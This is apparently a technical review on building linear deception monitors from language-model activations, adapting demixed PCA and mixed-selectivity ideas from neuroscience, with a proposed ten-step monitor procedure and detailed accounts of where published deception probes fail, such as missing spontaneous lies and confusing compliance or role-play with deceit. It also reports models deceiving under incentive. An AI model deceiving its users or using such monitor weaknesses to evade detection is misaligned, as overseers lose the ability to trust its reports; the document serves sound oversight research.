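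This is a marginalization with two factors, position and sequence. In a neural recording, the residual would contain both the interaction between these factors and trial-to-trial noise. A language model computes the same activations each time it reads the same text, so its residual is all interaction. The residual includes the effect of the current token, which differs between sequences at the same position, and Song and Zhong warn that the residual is not negligible. For some analyses they add it to the context part, as Kobak and colleagues combine a stimulus's effect with its interaction with time. The position part then corresponds to the condition-independent activity in a brain.

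The position part occupied few dimensions, about 8 to 13 on average across layers. On the same collection of web text, its magnitude along the main direction, relative to the whole activation with its mean removed, was 0.84 in GPT-2 but 0.14 in Llama 2. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token before the first layer, whereas Llama 2 brings position in through the attention calculation, which may explain much of the difference. Removing the position part from a model like Llama 2 might therefore matter less than removing condition-independent activity from the monkey and rat recordings, where it held most of the signal variance. But unlike chunks of web text, conversations have counterparts to the events of a trial, such as the end of a question or the start of a tool call, and their shared changes over time could be larger.

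Position and context vectors were almost perpendicular in GPT-2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05. In Llama 2, the similarity was between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the text, compared with roughly 0.1 for random vectors. With this overlap, a readout along a context direction could also respond slightly to position.

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the same averaging to 32,000 samples of equal length in variants of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct position vectors. Later tokens acquired theirs over the following layers, largely from those first few. The researchers trained the variants on texts of 2,048 tokens and then ran them on texts of 8,192. In the variants that performed poorly on the longer texts,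 the position vectors changed rapidly beyond token 2,048. A position part estimated from short transcripts may therefore be wrong for long ones.

The sequence label $c$ is too specific for a monitor, because every new transcript is a new sequence. The researcher has to replace it with factors that recur across transcripts, such as deception and instruction. The deception part is then the average context vector of the deceptive transcripts minus the overall average, with all combinations of the other factors weighted equally.

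### Task, token and their interactions

How much of an activation such factors explain depends on the data. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by one of three hidden tasks. In one experiment, the tasks were loaded dice, and each token was an independent roll. In another, they were Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current token. Another experiment used linear regression problems.

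At the end of a sequence, the task and the current token together explained all but 0.4% to 8.4% of the variance, depending on the layer and experiment. The interaction of task and token made up at most 1.3% of the explained variance for the dice, but for the Markov chains it rose from under 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last. This is expected because a Markov chain's next token depends on the combination of task and current token, and the last layers produce that prediction. A monitor that reads the average effect of the task would miss about half of the explained variation in the last layer, so it would work better on an earlier one. In 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues likewise found that task directions captured activations best at middle depth, with one exception.

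The decomposition failed on sequences that hid a balanced string of brackets among random tokens. Where the model had to match a bracket to a much earlier one, using the identity of the string and the last three brackets as factors left nearly all the variance unexplained. Using the number of open brackets instead left 58% to 84% unexplained, while using the full string of preceding brackets left only about 3%. A large residual can therefore mean the researcher chose the wrong factors.

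*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fully decomposes activations in Llama 3.1 8B in this way. Each prompt gave an event's start and end months, then a third month, and the model had to supply a fourth so that the interval from the third to the fourth matched the interval from the first to the second. The dataset contained all $12^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations of the three given months, each in 10 versions with different names, nouns and dates. The activation at the last token then equals the sum of a mean, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

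The interval between the first two months can appear only in their interaction. Averaging over the second month includes every interval equally often, so the interval cancels out of the first month's main effect. For the same reason, the answer can appear only in the three-way interaction. Arora and colleagues found the interval in the middle layers, while the three-way interaction became organized by the answer only around layers 17 and 18 of 32.

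Lying is likewise an interaction when the factors are belief and statement. The researcher can instead use "lie or not" and the statement as the factors, which turns lying into a main effect without changing the four combinations. This relabeling doesn't change the activations, so a linear monitor still works only at layers where the model has already combined belief and statement into a signal that a weighted sum of the activations can detect.

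### dPCA on embeddings of stories

*Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* used dPCA itself, but on vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model rather than a residual stream. The researchers split each participant's typed accounts of Cinderella and of a daily routine into sentence-like units and converted each unit into a vector of 1,536 numbers. They sorted the units into 10 equal time bins and averaged their vectors within each bin and across participants, which left 20 vectors, one for each combination of account type and bin.

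In a test on 10,000 short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a classifier using only the first time component distinguished the first half of a story from the second with 62.9% accuracy. The component for the type of account reached 53.8%, which was not significantly better than chance. The time component carried over to new material, but 62.9% is far too low for a monitor. The test also doesn't show that dPCA was necessary, since an ordinary probe trained to tell early units from late ones might have done as well.

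### Aligning transcripts of different lengths

dPCA needs the same time points in every trial, but one response may have 40 tokens and another 900. Token 30 might fall in the conclusion of the first and the introduction of the second. Averaging each response over its tokens avoids the problem of alignment, but it does not fully remove position. The average for a long response includes position vectors that a short response never reaches. If deceptive responses tend to be longer, length becomes another confound.

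Kobak and colleagues had the same difficulty with rats that set their own pace. They picked five events in each trial, such as entering the odour port and receiving the reward, and stretched or compressed the recording between events until the events lined up across trials. As a check, they also took the 450 milliseconds on either side of each event and joined these segments together. The two methods gave similar components.

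The 10 time bins of the story study are a simple form of stretching. Stretching works for finished text, but a monitor that runs while the model is writing can't use it because the response's final length is still unknown. Cutting around landmarks avoids this problem because the monitor can detect each landmark as it occurs. Suitable landmarks include the end of the user's message, the start of the response, the end of the chain of thought and the start of a tool call.

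Landmarks can also hold the current token constant, because chat formats mark the boundaries between turns with fixed tokens. Arora and colleagues' prompts about months for Llama 3.1 8B similarly all ended with the word "and". They also required every version of a prompt to have the same number of tokens, so they left out prompts about hours of the day for three of the four model families, which split 10, 11 and 12 into separate digits. Freely generated responses cannot be controlled this strictly.

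Landmarks omit the text between them. A lie in the middle of a long answer may leave little trace at the answer's end, so a monitor may need to combine landmark scores with an average over the response.

### Thousands of dimensions and hundreds of prompts

With 400 prompts and activations of 8,192 entries, a linear probe without a penalty can nearly always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Separating the training data perfectly is therefore not evidence of demixing, and the ridge penalty is essential.

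The computation itself is not a problem. The regression from the previous section can be rewritten as

$$A = X_\phi\,(X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1} X^\top$$

For a single time point, the matrix to invert now has 400 rows and columns instead of 8,192.

Another option is to reduce the activations with ordinary PCA first, as Mante and colleagues did when they kept 12 components. This is risky if the monitored property accounts for little of the variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the share of variance along a direction that separates true from false statements. On three of five tasks, this direction accounted for about 1% or less, while the perpendicular direction with the most variance accounted for 28% to 36%. On the other two tasks, the truth direction accounted for 14% and 17%. In a space of thousands of dimensions, even 0.5% is far more than the average direction's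 share, so keeping a few hundred components might well preserve the truth direction, but keeping 12 might not.

Each additional factor also multiplies the number of prompts. Five two-valued factors have 26 interactions and 32 combinations, which require 640 transcripts at 20 per combination. Adding a fourth month to Arora and colleagues' experiment would have raised the number of combinations from 1,728 to 20,736. They limited the number by crossing only the variables they wanted to study and treating prompts that differed only in names, nouns and dates as repeated versions of the same combination. A monitor's designer could similarly vary topics and names at random, as long as they are unrelated to the label, and fully cross only the most likely confounds.

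Editing a prompt is itself a likely confound. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations for six properties, one of them related to evaluation. The raw differences between average activations mostly reflected a shared signal that the prompt had been edited, whichever property the edit was meant to change. Separately trained probes had nearly perpendicular weights, but unrelated vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. To control for the effect of editing, a dataset should include prompts with a neutral edit of similar length.

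### Decisions that the experimenter cannot assign

A researcher can put an instruction to lie in half of the prompts but cannot control how many of the responses are lies. If a model deceives in 2% of its responses without being told to, collecting 50 deceptive responses takes about 2,500 samples. Those 50 will probably come from an unusual subset of prompts, which would confound deception with topic. Sampling many responses to each prompt and keeping only the prompts that produced both honest and deceptive responses reduces this confound.

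The Goldowsky-Dill recipe uses responses written for the model, which makes it easy to get examples of every combination of the task variables. But this controls only the text, and a model that reads a false statement attributed to it may not be in the same internal state as one that produces the statement itself.

Reweighting can't make up for having very few examples of a combination. If one combination has 500 examples and another has 5, equal weighting makes each rare example count 100 times as much, and a single odd transcript can change the decoder's direction. Kobak and colleagues kept only neurons with at least five trials in every condition for the monkey experiments, and at least two for the rat experiments. A monitor fitted to thousands of dimensions would presumably need many more examples per combination.

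### Scoring a single transcript

dPCA aims to reconstruct averages, whereas a monitor has to judge one transcript. Suppose honest and deceptive scores differ on average by one standard deviation and follow bell curves of equal width. Averages over 100 transcripts would differ by 10 standard deviations, which looks like perfect separation. On single transcripts, the AUROC would be 0.76, and the monitor would catch only 9% of deceptive cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

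The decoder therefore has to account for how transcripts vary within each combination. The story study's fit could not do this directly because the researchers averaged over participants first. Kobak and colleagues add the within-condition covariance to the matrix they invert, which gives less weight to noisy directions. A language model researcher can do the same, including the correlations between entries, or fit the decoder to individual transcripts.

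### A procedure for building a demixed monitor

The following procedure is a construction from these studies and not a tested system. It uses deception as the example.

1. **Choose the factors.** Take deception as the target and cross it with the most likely confounds, such as an instruction to deceive and the prompt format. Include neutral edits among the prompts, and vary topics and names at random.
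2. **Collect every combination.** Sample several responses to each prompt and label each response by what the model did, not by what the prompt asked for. If a combination stays nearly empty, collect more data or drop that factor, and don't claim that the monitor ignores it.
3. **Record activations at landmarks.** Save the residual stream at the end of the prompt, the start of the response and its end, at several layers. Add an average over the response, and check whether its length differs between honest and deceptive cases.
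4. **Hold out data by prompt.** Keep all responses to one prompt on the same side of the split, so that the decoder can't succeed by recognising the prompt. Set aside some formats or scenarios completely for a final test.
5. **Centre and weight the training data.** At each layer and landmark, subtract the mean, with every combination counting equally. Weight each transcript by one over the number of transcripts in its combination.
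6. **Measure the parts.** Compute how much variance belongs to deception, to each confound and to their interactions. A layer where deception interacts strongly with format is a poor choice for a single linear readout.
7. **Fit the decoder to individual transcripts.** For a yes-or-no label at one landmark, weighted ridge regression gives the dPCA solution. With several landmarks, use dPCA to look for a few shared axes, or fit a separate probe at each. Choose the penalty and layer on held-out prompts.
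8. **Test the demixing.** Among held-out transcripts with the same instruction and format, the score should rank deceptive responses above honest ones. Among honest responses, it should not distinguish those given under an instruction to deceive from the rest, so the AUROC for the instruction should be close to 0.5. Repeat this for deceptive responses and for the other confounds.
9. **Combine the scores.** If the monitor reads several landmarks, fix a rule that turns their scores into one number per transcript, and choose it without using the final test data.
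10. **Set the threshold.** Run the complete monitor on ordinary conversations and take the 99th percentile of their final scores for a 1% false-positive rate. Do the same for a logistic-regression probe fitted to the same transcripts, then compare how many deceptive cases each catches in the scenarios set aside in step 4. The sample of ordinary conversations should be large, since in a sample of 1,000 only about 10 determine where the threshold falls.

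## Mixed selectivity and what it does to a linear readout

A single linear readout of deception can fail at a layer where deception interacts strongly with format or instruction, because of how the units combine these variables. Neuroscientists say a unit has *mixed selectivity* if it responds to several task variables. The mixing is *linear* if the unit's response is a sum of separate effects, one for each variable, and *nonlinear* if the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

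Linear and nonlinear mixing affect a monitor differently. Linear mixing makes single units hard to interpret, but a probe that reads all the units can still isolate each variable. Nonlinear mixing can give a variable different directions in different contexts, so a probe trained in one context may fail in another.

### Two variables with and without an interaction

Let $s$ be +1 for a deceptive response and −1 for an honest one, and let $d$ be +1 if the prompt includes an instruction to deceive and −1 if it doesn't. With the overall mean subtracted, the average activations of the four combinations always have the form

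$$x = s\,u + d\,v + sd\,w$$

If $w$ is zero, the mixing is linear. Changing $s$ from −1 to +1 then moves the activity by $2u$, whatever the instruction. If $u$ and $v$ don't lie along the same line, as in the earlier example with $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$, some set of weights responds to $s$ and ignores $d$. With more variables, their directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

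If $w$ is not zero, changing $s$ moves the activity by $2(u+w)$ with the instruction and by $2(u-w)$ without it. For example, three units might have activity $(s,\ d,\ k\,sd)$, where $k$ sets the size of the interaction. With the instruction, the activity is $(1,1,k)$ for deceptive responses and $(-1,1,-k)$ for honest ones, so the weights of a probe trained only on these prompts point along $(1,0,k)$. Without the instruction, a deceptive response scores $1-k^2$ on this probe and an honest one scores $k^2-1$, so honest responses score higher than deceptive ones when $k$ exceeds 1.

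The table gives the accuracy of three readouts when each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| $k$ | Cosine between the two effects of $s$ | $s$, trained with the instruction and tested without | $s$, trained on all four combinations | Product $sd$, read from the third unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 99.6% | 100% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
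| 2 | −0.6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A probe trained on all four combinations gives the third unit zero weight and works for every $k$. A linear monitor can therefore still work under nonlinear mixing, but the choice of training conditions matters much more.

Crossed training also fails if $s$ has no effect of its own. Suppose two units have activity $(d,\ sd)$. The deceptive cases are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the honest ones are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. This is the *exclusive-or* pattern, in which the label depends on whether two signs agree. A probe can separate deceptive from honest responses perfectly within each context, but the two contexts need opposite weights. Both pairs of cases average to zero, so any weighted sum has the same average for both, and no threshold can separate them. A monitor would need a nonlinear detector or a separate probe for each context.

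Sometimes, though, the monitor must detect the combination itself. When $k=0$, no weighted sum can classify the product $sd$, for the same reason. Lying is such a case because it is an interaction of belief and statement. If a model's activations mixed the two only linearly, no linear monitor could separate lies from honest statements in general.

### Why nonlinear mixing raises dimensionality

Three two-valued variables make eight conditions. If the variables' effects on the activations add, the eight average activations are the corners of a slanted box, which has only three dimensions. There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four, and a linear readout can make only seven of them in this case. Nonlinear mixing can add four more dimensions, one for each of the three pairwise interactions and one for the three-way interaction. With all seven dimensions, a linear readout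 can make all 35 splits.

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. The neurons responded to varied and seemingly disordered mixtures of task variables, and each variable remained decodable from the population even after the researchers removed individual neurons' selectivity for it. They argued that this diverse nonlinear mixing made the activity high-dimensional, so a downstream neuron taking a weighted sum could compute many different functions of the task variables.

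When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed. This suggests that the extra dimensions matter for behaviour, although the correlation can't show that losing them caused the errors.

### Cross-condition generalization and the parallelism score

When activity is high-dimensional enough for a linear readout to make any split of the conditions, success on one split is weak evidence that the activity represents the corresponding variable consistently. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, introduced a stricter test called *cross-condition generalization performance*. It measures a linear decoder's accuracy on conditions absent from its training data, averaged over the ways of choosing those conditions. Ordinary cross-validation holds out only some trials from each condition, so the decoder has seen every condition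 in training.

Their *parallelism score* doesn't require a decoder. For a variable such as deception, each context has a vector from the honest average to the deceptive average. The score is the cosine of the angle between two of these vectors, averaged over all pairs of contexts. Bernardi and colleagues do not assume which honest condition belongs with which deceptive one, so they try every one-to-one pairing and keep the highest average. In the three-unit example with $k=0.5$, the score is 0.6. With $k=2$ it is 0 rather than −0.6, because pairing each deceptive case with the honest case from the other context gives perpendicular vectors.

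A decoder can fail to generalize even when a variable's directions are parallel across contexts. In the earlier two-unit example, the effect of $s$ is parallel to $(2,1)$ in both contexts, so its parallelism score is 1. A decoder trained only on cases with $d=+1$ has weights along $(2,1)$, scores the two training cases 10 and 0, and sets its threshold at 5. The cases with $d=-1$ score 0 and −10, which is the correct order, but both scores are below the threshold, so the decoder classifies both cases as honest and is right half the time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that generalization can fail in this way when the directions of different variables are not perpendicular. In a monitor, this failure would show up in the detection rate at a fixed threshold but not in AUROC computed within each context.

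They applied both measures to 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. Once a monkey had experienced the reversal with one image, it performed above chance on images it had not yet seen since the switch, apparently because it had inferred which of two contexts it was in.

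An ordinary decoder could read the context with about 90% accuracy both from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex shortly after an image appeared and from the anterior cingulate cortex just before the image. Cross-condition generalization, however, was at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and about 80% in the anterior cingulate cortex. A probe's accuracy on held-out examples from familiar conditions is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy in new ones.

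The two properties usually trade off. As $k$ grows in the table, the product becomes easier to read and a probe trained in one context transfers less well. But at $k=0.5$ both readouts are nearly perfect, and the monkey data also showed a compromise between the two properties. Before the image appeared, context and reward generalized across conditions in all three areas, while the average decoding accuracy over all 35 splits was between 0.70 and 0.75. Bernardi and colleagues also simulated additive activity tuned to generalize equally well, and its average decoding accuracy was clearly lower.

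Generalization of the context also declined when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.065 to 0.107 depending on the area. The researchers contrast this with ordinary decoding, which did not change significantly. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary accuracy still fell by 0.053 to 0.069, with a much larger margin of error. Together with the results of Rigotti and colleagues, this suggests that animals may need both enough dimensions to combine variables and directions consistent enough to reuse.

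Bernardi and colleagues found the same gap between decoding and generalization in a small artificial network. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was even and whether it was greater than 4. A linear decoder trained on the network's last hidden layer could make all 35 splits of the digits into two groups of four with accuracy close to 1. However, the decoder generalized significantly to digits outside its training set only for the two splits that the network had learned to report.

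### Context directions in language models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, adapted the reversal task to text and measured both quantities in Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The model read a history of nonsense words, left or right responses and rewards, then chose a response to the next word. The correct responses to all four words reversed from time to time without notice. Zeng and Wang divided sessions by whether the model chose correctly more often than chance on the next word it had not yet seen since a reversal.

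The models represented the word's identity almost perfectly in both groups of sessions, and its direction carried over between contexts. The direction for context was less consistent. In sessions without inference, a decoder trained on one pair of words and tested on another identified the context with 75.4% accuracy, and the parallelism score was 0.407. In sessions with inference, the figures were 85.0% and 0.495. The difference was clearest in the upper layers. Larger models inferred the reversal more often and tended to have more consistent context directions, so model size may explain part of the difference.

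Context generalized better just before the current word than just after it, as it did in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex just before an image appeared compared with just after. A monitor for a property that persists through a conversation might therefore work better if it reads activations before the model combines that property with new input. Neither experiment tested this for a safety-relevant property.

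Zeng and Wang also trained models on sequences from the task, which raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and generalization of the context from 0.591 to 0.666. When they instead trained the models only to make each variable's direction consistent across conditions, the share rose to 43.2%. This supports a causal role for the geometry, but this second training used the context labels, so it may also have taught the models about the contexts in other ways.

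### How consistent directions arise in training

In Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), *How are linear representations learned?*, the central quantity is the same cosine, for two variables with a fixed pairing. If the interaction $w$ is perpendicular to the main effect $u$, the cosine is

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

In the three-unit example, $\nu$ is $k^2$. Yang and colleagues also derive how often a probe trained in one context errs in another:

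$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the vector between the two class averages in the new context, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2.3% when $\alpha=1$, 16% when $\alpha=0.5$ and 50% when $\alpha=0$. The formula assumes the threshold moves to the midpoint between the classes in the new context. A monitor with a fixed threshold can do worse, as in the two-unit example.

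Yang and colleagues solve the full training dynamics of a simplified network without nonlinear units. At the end of training, $\nu$ is the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the training targets. The directions become perfectly parallel if the two variables combine additively in either the inputs or the targets. A classifier trained to report each variable separately has additive targets, but they note that the interaction may not be negligible in the targets of a language model, which learns to predict the next token. Their theory also predicts that the directions are more parallel in deeper layers when the targets are more additive than the inputs.

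Nonlinear units weaken parallelism in this theory, so Yang and colleagues removed some from Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. They replaced the nonlinear function in the last block before the readout with one that passes its input through unchanged. They tested 18 variables, each a difference between two languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs per variable. Parallelism increased for all 18, but the probes' accuracy on new conditions improved by only about one percentage point on average.

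*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) explains why training may produce nonlinear mixing. The paper studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through. In one task, the label depended on the exclusive-or of two inputs, and a third input separated the classes linearly by an adjustable margin. The networks learned whichever solution reduced the error faster, and they switched to the exclusive-or solution while the linear one was still available. In a larger task with several contexts, the networks reused groups of units in more than one context, and other groups corrected the resulting errors. Adding contexts or layers strengthened this tendency. A language model may therefore mix deception with its context nonlinearly even if a simpler arrangement would work.

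### Whether single neurons are mixed

Much of the debate about mixing in language models concerns neurons in the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) distinguishes this from distributed coding, in which one feature is spread over many neurons but need not share its directions with other features.

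Individual neurons may still be useful units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to find more interpretable units. This suggests that researchers don't always need to replace neurons with other units, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single function.

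The proportion of single-purpose neurons may depend on model size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons with matching activity in independently trained models. The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matches, so their share would fall by about 60%. The matching neurons became more selective in larger models, while the rest, whose share grew, stayed less selective.

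Neuroscientists mostly describe selectivity as a continuum. Bayones and colleagues conclude that a population can have separable readouts even when its neurons mix variables to continuously varying degrees and don't form distinct classes. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) takes a similar view and adds that purely linear mixing is rare. However, Bernardi and colleagues cite several studies that observed it, and note that the linear part of a single neuron's response often dominates.

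Some of the disagreement between neuroscience and interpretability may be about definitions. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), a study of navigation, found some neurons that responded only to a particular combination of a remembered cue and a visible one. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity. But an interpretability researcher who found a neuron that responded only to sarcasm in French might reasonably say that it represented a single feature.

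The dispute matters less than it might seem for a monitor that reads the whole residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream, and that vector is usually spread over most of the stream's entries, so an entry can respond to many task variables even if each neuron responds to only one. Rotating the axes of activation space changes what each entry responds to, but a ridge probe trained on the rotated activations gives the same scores, because its penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector.

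Saha and colleagues tried to disable one task while sparing another in small recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks, and scored how selective the damage was. In networks with one kind of nonlinear unit, removing individual units gave a score of 0.00. Removing subspaces found by rotating the axes gave 0.37, and allowing the subspaces to be non-perpendicular gave 0.47.

Superposition is a more serious concern for a linear readout. A space with 8,192 dimensions has at most 8,192 linearly independent directions, so if a model has more features than that, no probe for one feature can cancel all the others. The probe can still work well when few features are active at once, but it learns to cancel only those that vary in its training data.

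Single-purpose neurons would help in building a monitor that reads only a few neurons, which has fewer weights to fit and is easier to inspect. They would not ensure that a probe works in new contexts. Suppose one neuron is active only when a model lies under instruction, and another only when it lies without being told to. Each neuron has a single purpose, but the directions for lying in the two contexts are perpendicular. A probe trained on instructed lies would give the second neuron no weight and miss every unprompted lie.

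## What probes learn when the property is confounded with something else

A deception probe may miss unprompted lies or flag harmless fiction for at least three reasons. Its training data may have confounded deception with something else, such as an instruction. The label "deceptive" may cover several distinct properties, each with its own representation in the activations. Or deception may be a single property whose direction changes with context, as it can under nonlinear mixing.

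Demixing, which requires crossed data, is a remedy for confounds. It can't turn several properties into one, so if a label covers several properties, the monitor needs examples of each, or each property needs its own monitor. If a property's direction changes with context, crossed data let a probe find whatever part the contexts share, but that part may be small or absent. Published results rarely establish which of these problems a probe has, and often more than one could explain the results.

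### Compliance, falsehood and role-play

The best-documented confound is compliance, whether a response does what the prompt asked. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which each response is either true or compliant, but never both. The prompt asks a question such as "What is 7+6?" and requests the answer in square brackets. The response is either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square brackets. A probe that detects truth should have an AUROC near 1. On Llama 3.3 70B, the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, apart from one whose direction appears to be reversed. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.17, so it usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive than the wrong one.

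The training data may explain this. Every training statement is true, so a statement that comes after an instruction to deceive goes against that instruction. Cutting off the last five tokens hides most of this mismatch, but the opening of a true sentence may already fit the instruction poorly.

Removing one confound can leave another in place. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained a probe on truthful and dishonest responses to the same prompts, so the prompt alone could not predict the label. When von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same role-playing prompt, this probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe's fell below chance. But the Cundy and Gleave probe scored only 0.032 on the compliance test. In its training data, honest responses repeat information from the system prompt and dishonest ones contradict it, so the probe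 may have learned to detect conflict with the prompt.

Deception probes also flag falsehoods that aren't meant to fool anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe and another that the Goldowsky-Dill team trained on scenes in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth. In one test the user asked for sarcasm, and in another for "wrong answers only". A third used counterfactual statements. In the fourth, the model played a student in a rehearsal and recited a scripted excuse about a grandmother's surgery. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the responses in these tests.

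The results for characters with limited knowledge were mixed. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on scenes flagged 96% of responses and the instruction-pair probe only 4%. When the model spoke as an alien new to Earth, both probes flagged fewer than 36%. But the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country in the published example, so some of its responses may have been true.

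A confound in the training data explains much of the false-alarm problem. Neither training set includes harmless falsehoods labelled as honest, so training doesn't penalise a probe for treating falsehood or pretence as deception. Researchers could add sarcasm, games and recitals as honest examples and see whether the false alarms stop. Falsehood alone doesn't fully explain the probes' scores, because both probes flagged fewer than 36% of responses when the model paraphrased or translated deceptive lines instead of reciting them. However, those responses also included neutral commentary, which would have lowered a score averaged over all tokens.

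### Whether deception is one property

Natarajan and colleagues argue that different kinds of deception need different probes. They wrote 16 instruction pairs for specific kinds, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies. Another seven pairs covered harmless behaviours such as joking, and 34 reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B.

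The original instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation examples, reached a mean of 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

The larger gain is overstated because the researchers chose each winner on the same data they used to score it. Taking the highest of many noisy scores produces a gain even when all the probes are equally good. But some of the advantage is real, because when they chose the winner on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test sets for each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

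Real gains don't prove that the kinds are separate properties, because each instruction pair may bring its own confounds. The largest gain came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and answers truthfully about a software fault, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may flag true answers when the role calls for a lie. If so, the failure is another case of the compliance confound rather than evidence of a distinct kind of deception.

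The 16 type-specific probes also overlapped heavily. Their scores fell into four clusters, and the average correlation within one cluster of six probes was 0.85. The instruction pair accounted for a large share of the variance in performance, 71.0% in a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B. That share could reflect either the kind of deception or whatever the wording confounds with it, because changing the pair changes both.

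The labels themselves may mix pretence with deceit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares a model playing a deceptive character to an actor, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. It also reports that larger and newer models, when asked how plausible the MASK benchmark's scenarios were, generally found most of them unconvincing. Some of the lies in MASK may therefore be play-acting. Demixing can't separate pretence from deceit until someone labels them separately, and a transcript often doesn't show which is which.

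### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two directly in Llama 3.1 70B. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about the fact. The instructed prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. The spontaneous prompts only gave it an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so. Luikham's best probes gave these results:

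| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% | 0.918 |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception transfers better, as expected if the instructed data contain a confound. The instructed data are labeled by the instruction, regardless of what the model then did. In the spontaneous data, the prompt is only weakly predictive of the label. A probe at the prompt's last token had an AUROC of only 0.604, so a successful probe had to use the response. Luikham offers other explanations, including that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces and that a probe trained on subtle traces also detects obvious ones.

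The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 for random directions. A cosine near 0.5 has at least two possible explanations. The instruction may be a confound. In that case, the spontaneous direction could represent deception alone, while the instructed direction adds a perpendicular effect of the instruction that is 1.7 times as large as the effect of deception. Alternatively, the two kinds of deception may be partly distinct properties, with each direction combining a shared part and an equally large part of its own. Distinguishing between these explanations would require crossed data.

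The probe transferred much worse when it had to classify the kind of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses, but 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger gap. Its lie detectors for two Llama models had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 when the system prompt included an instruction to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when it did not. At the threshold in use, they flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. Luikham's scenarios all included an incentive to deceive, which may have made the spontaneous lies easier to detect.

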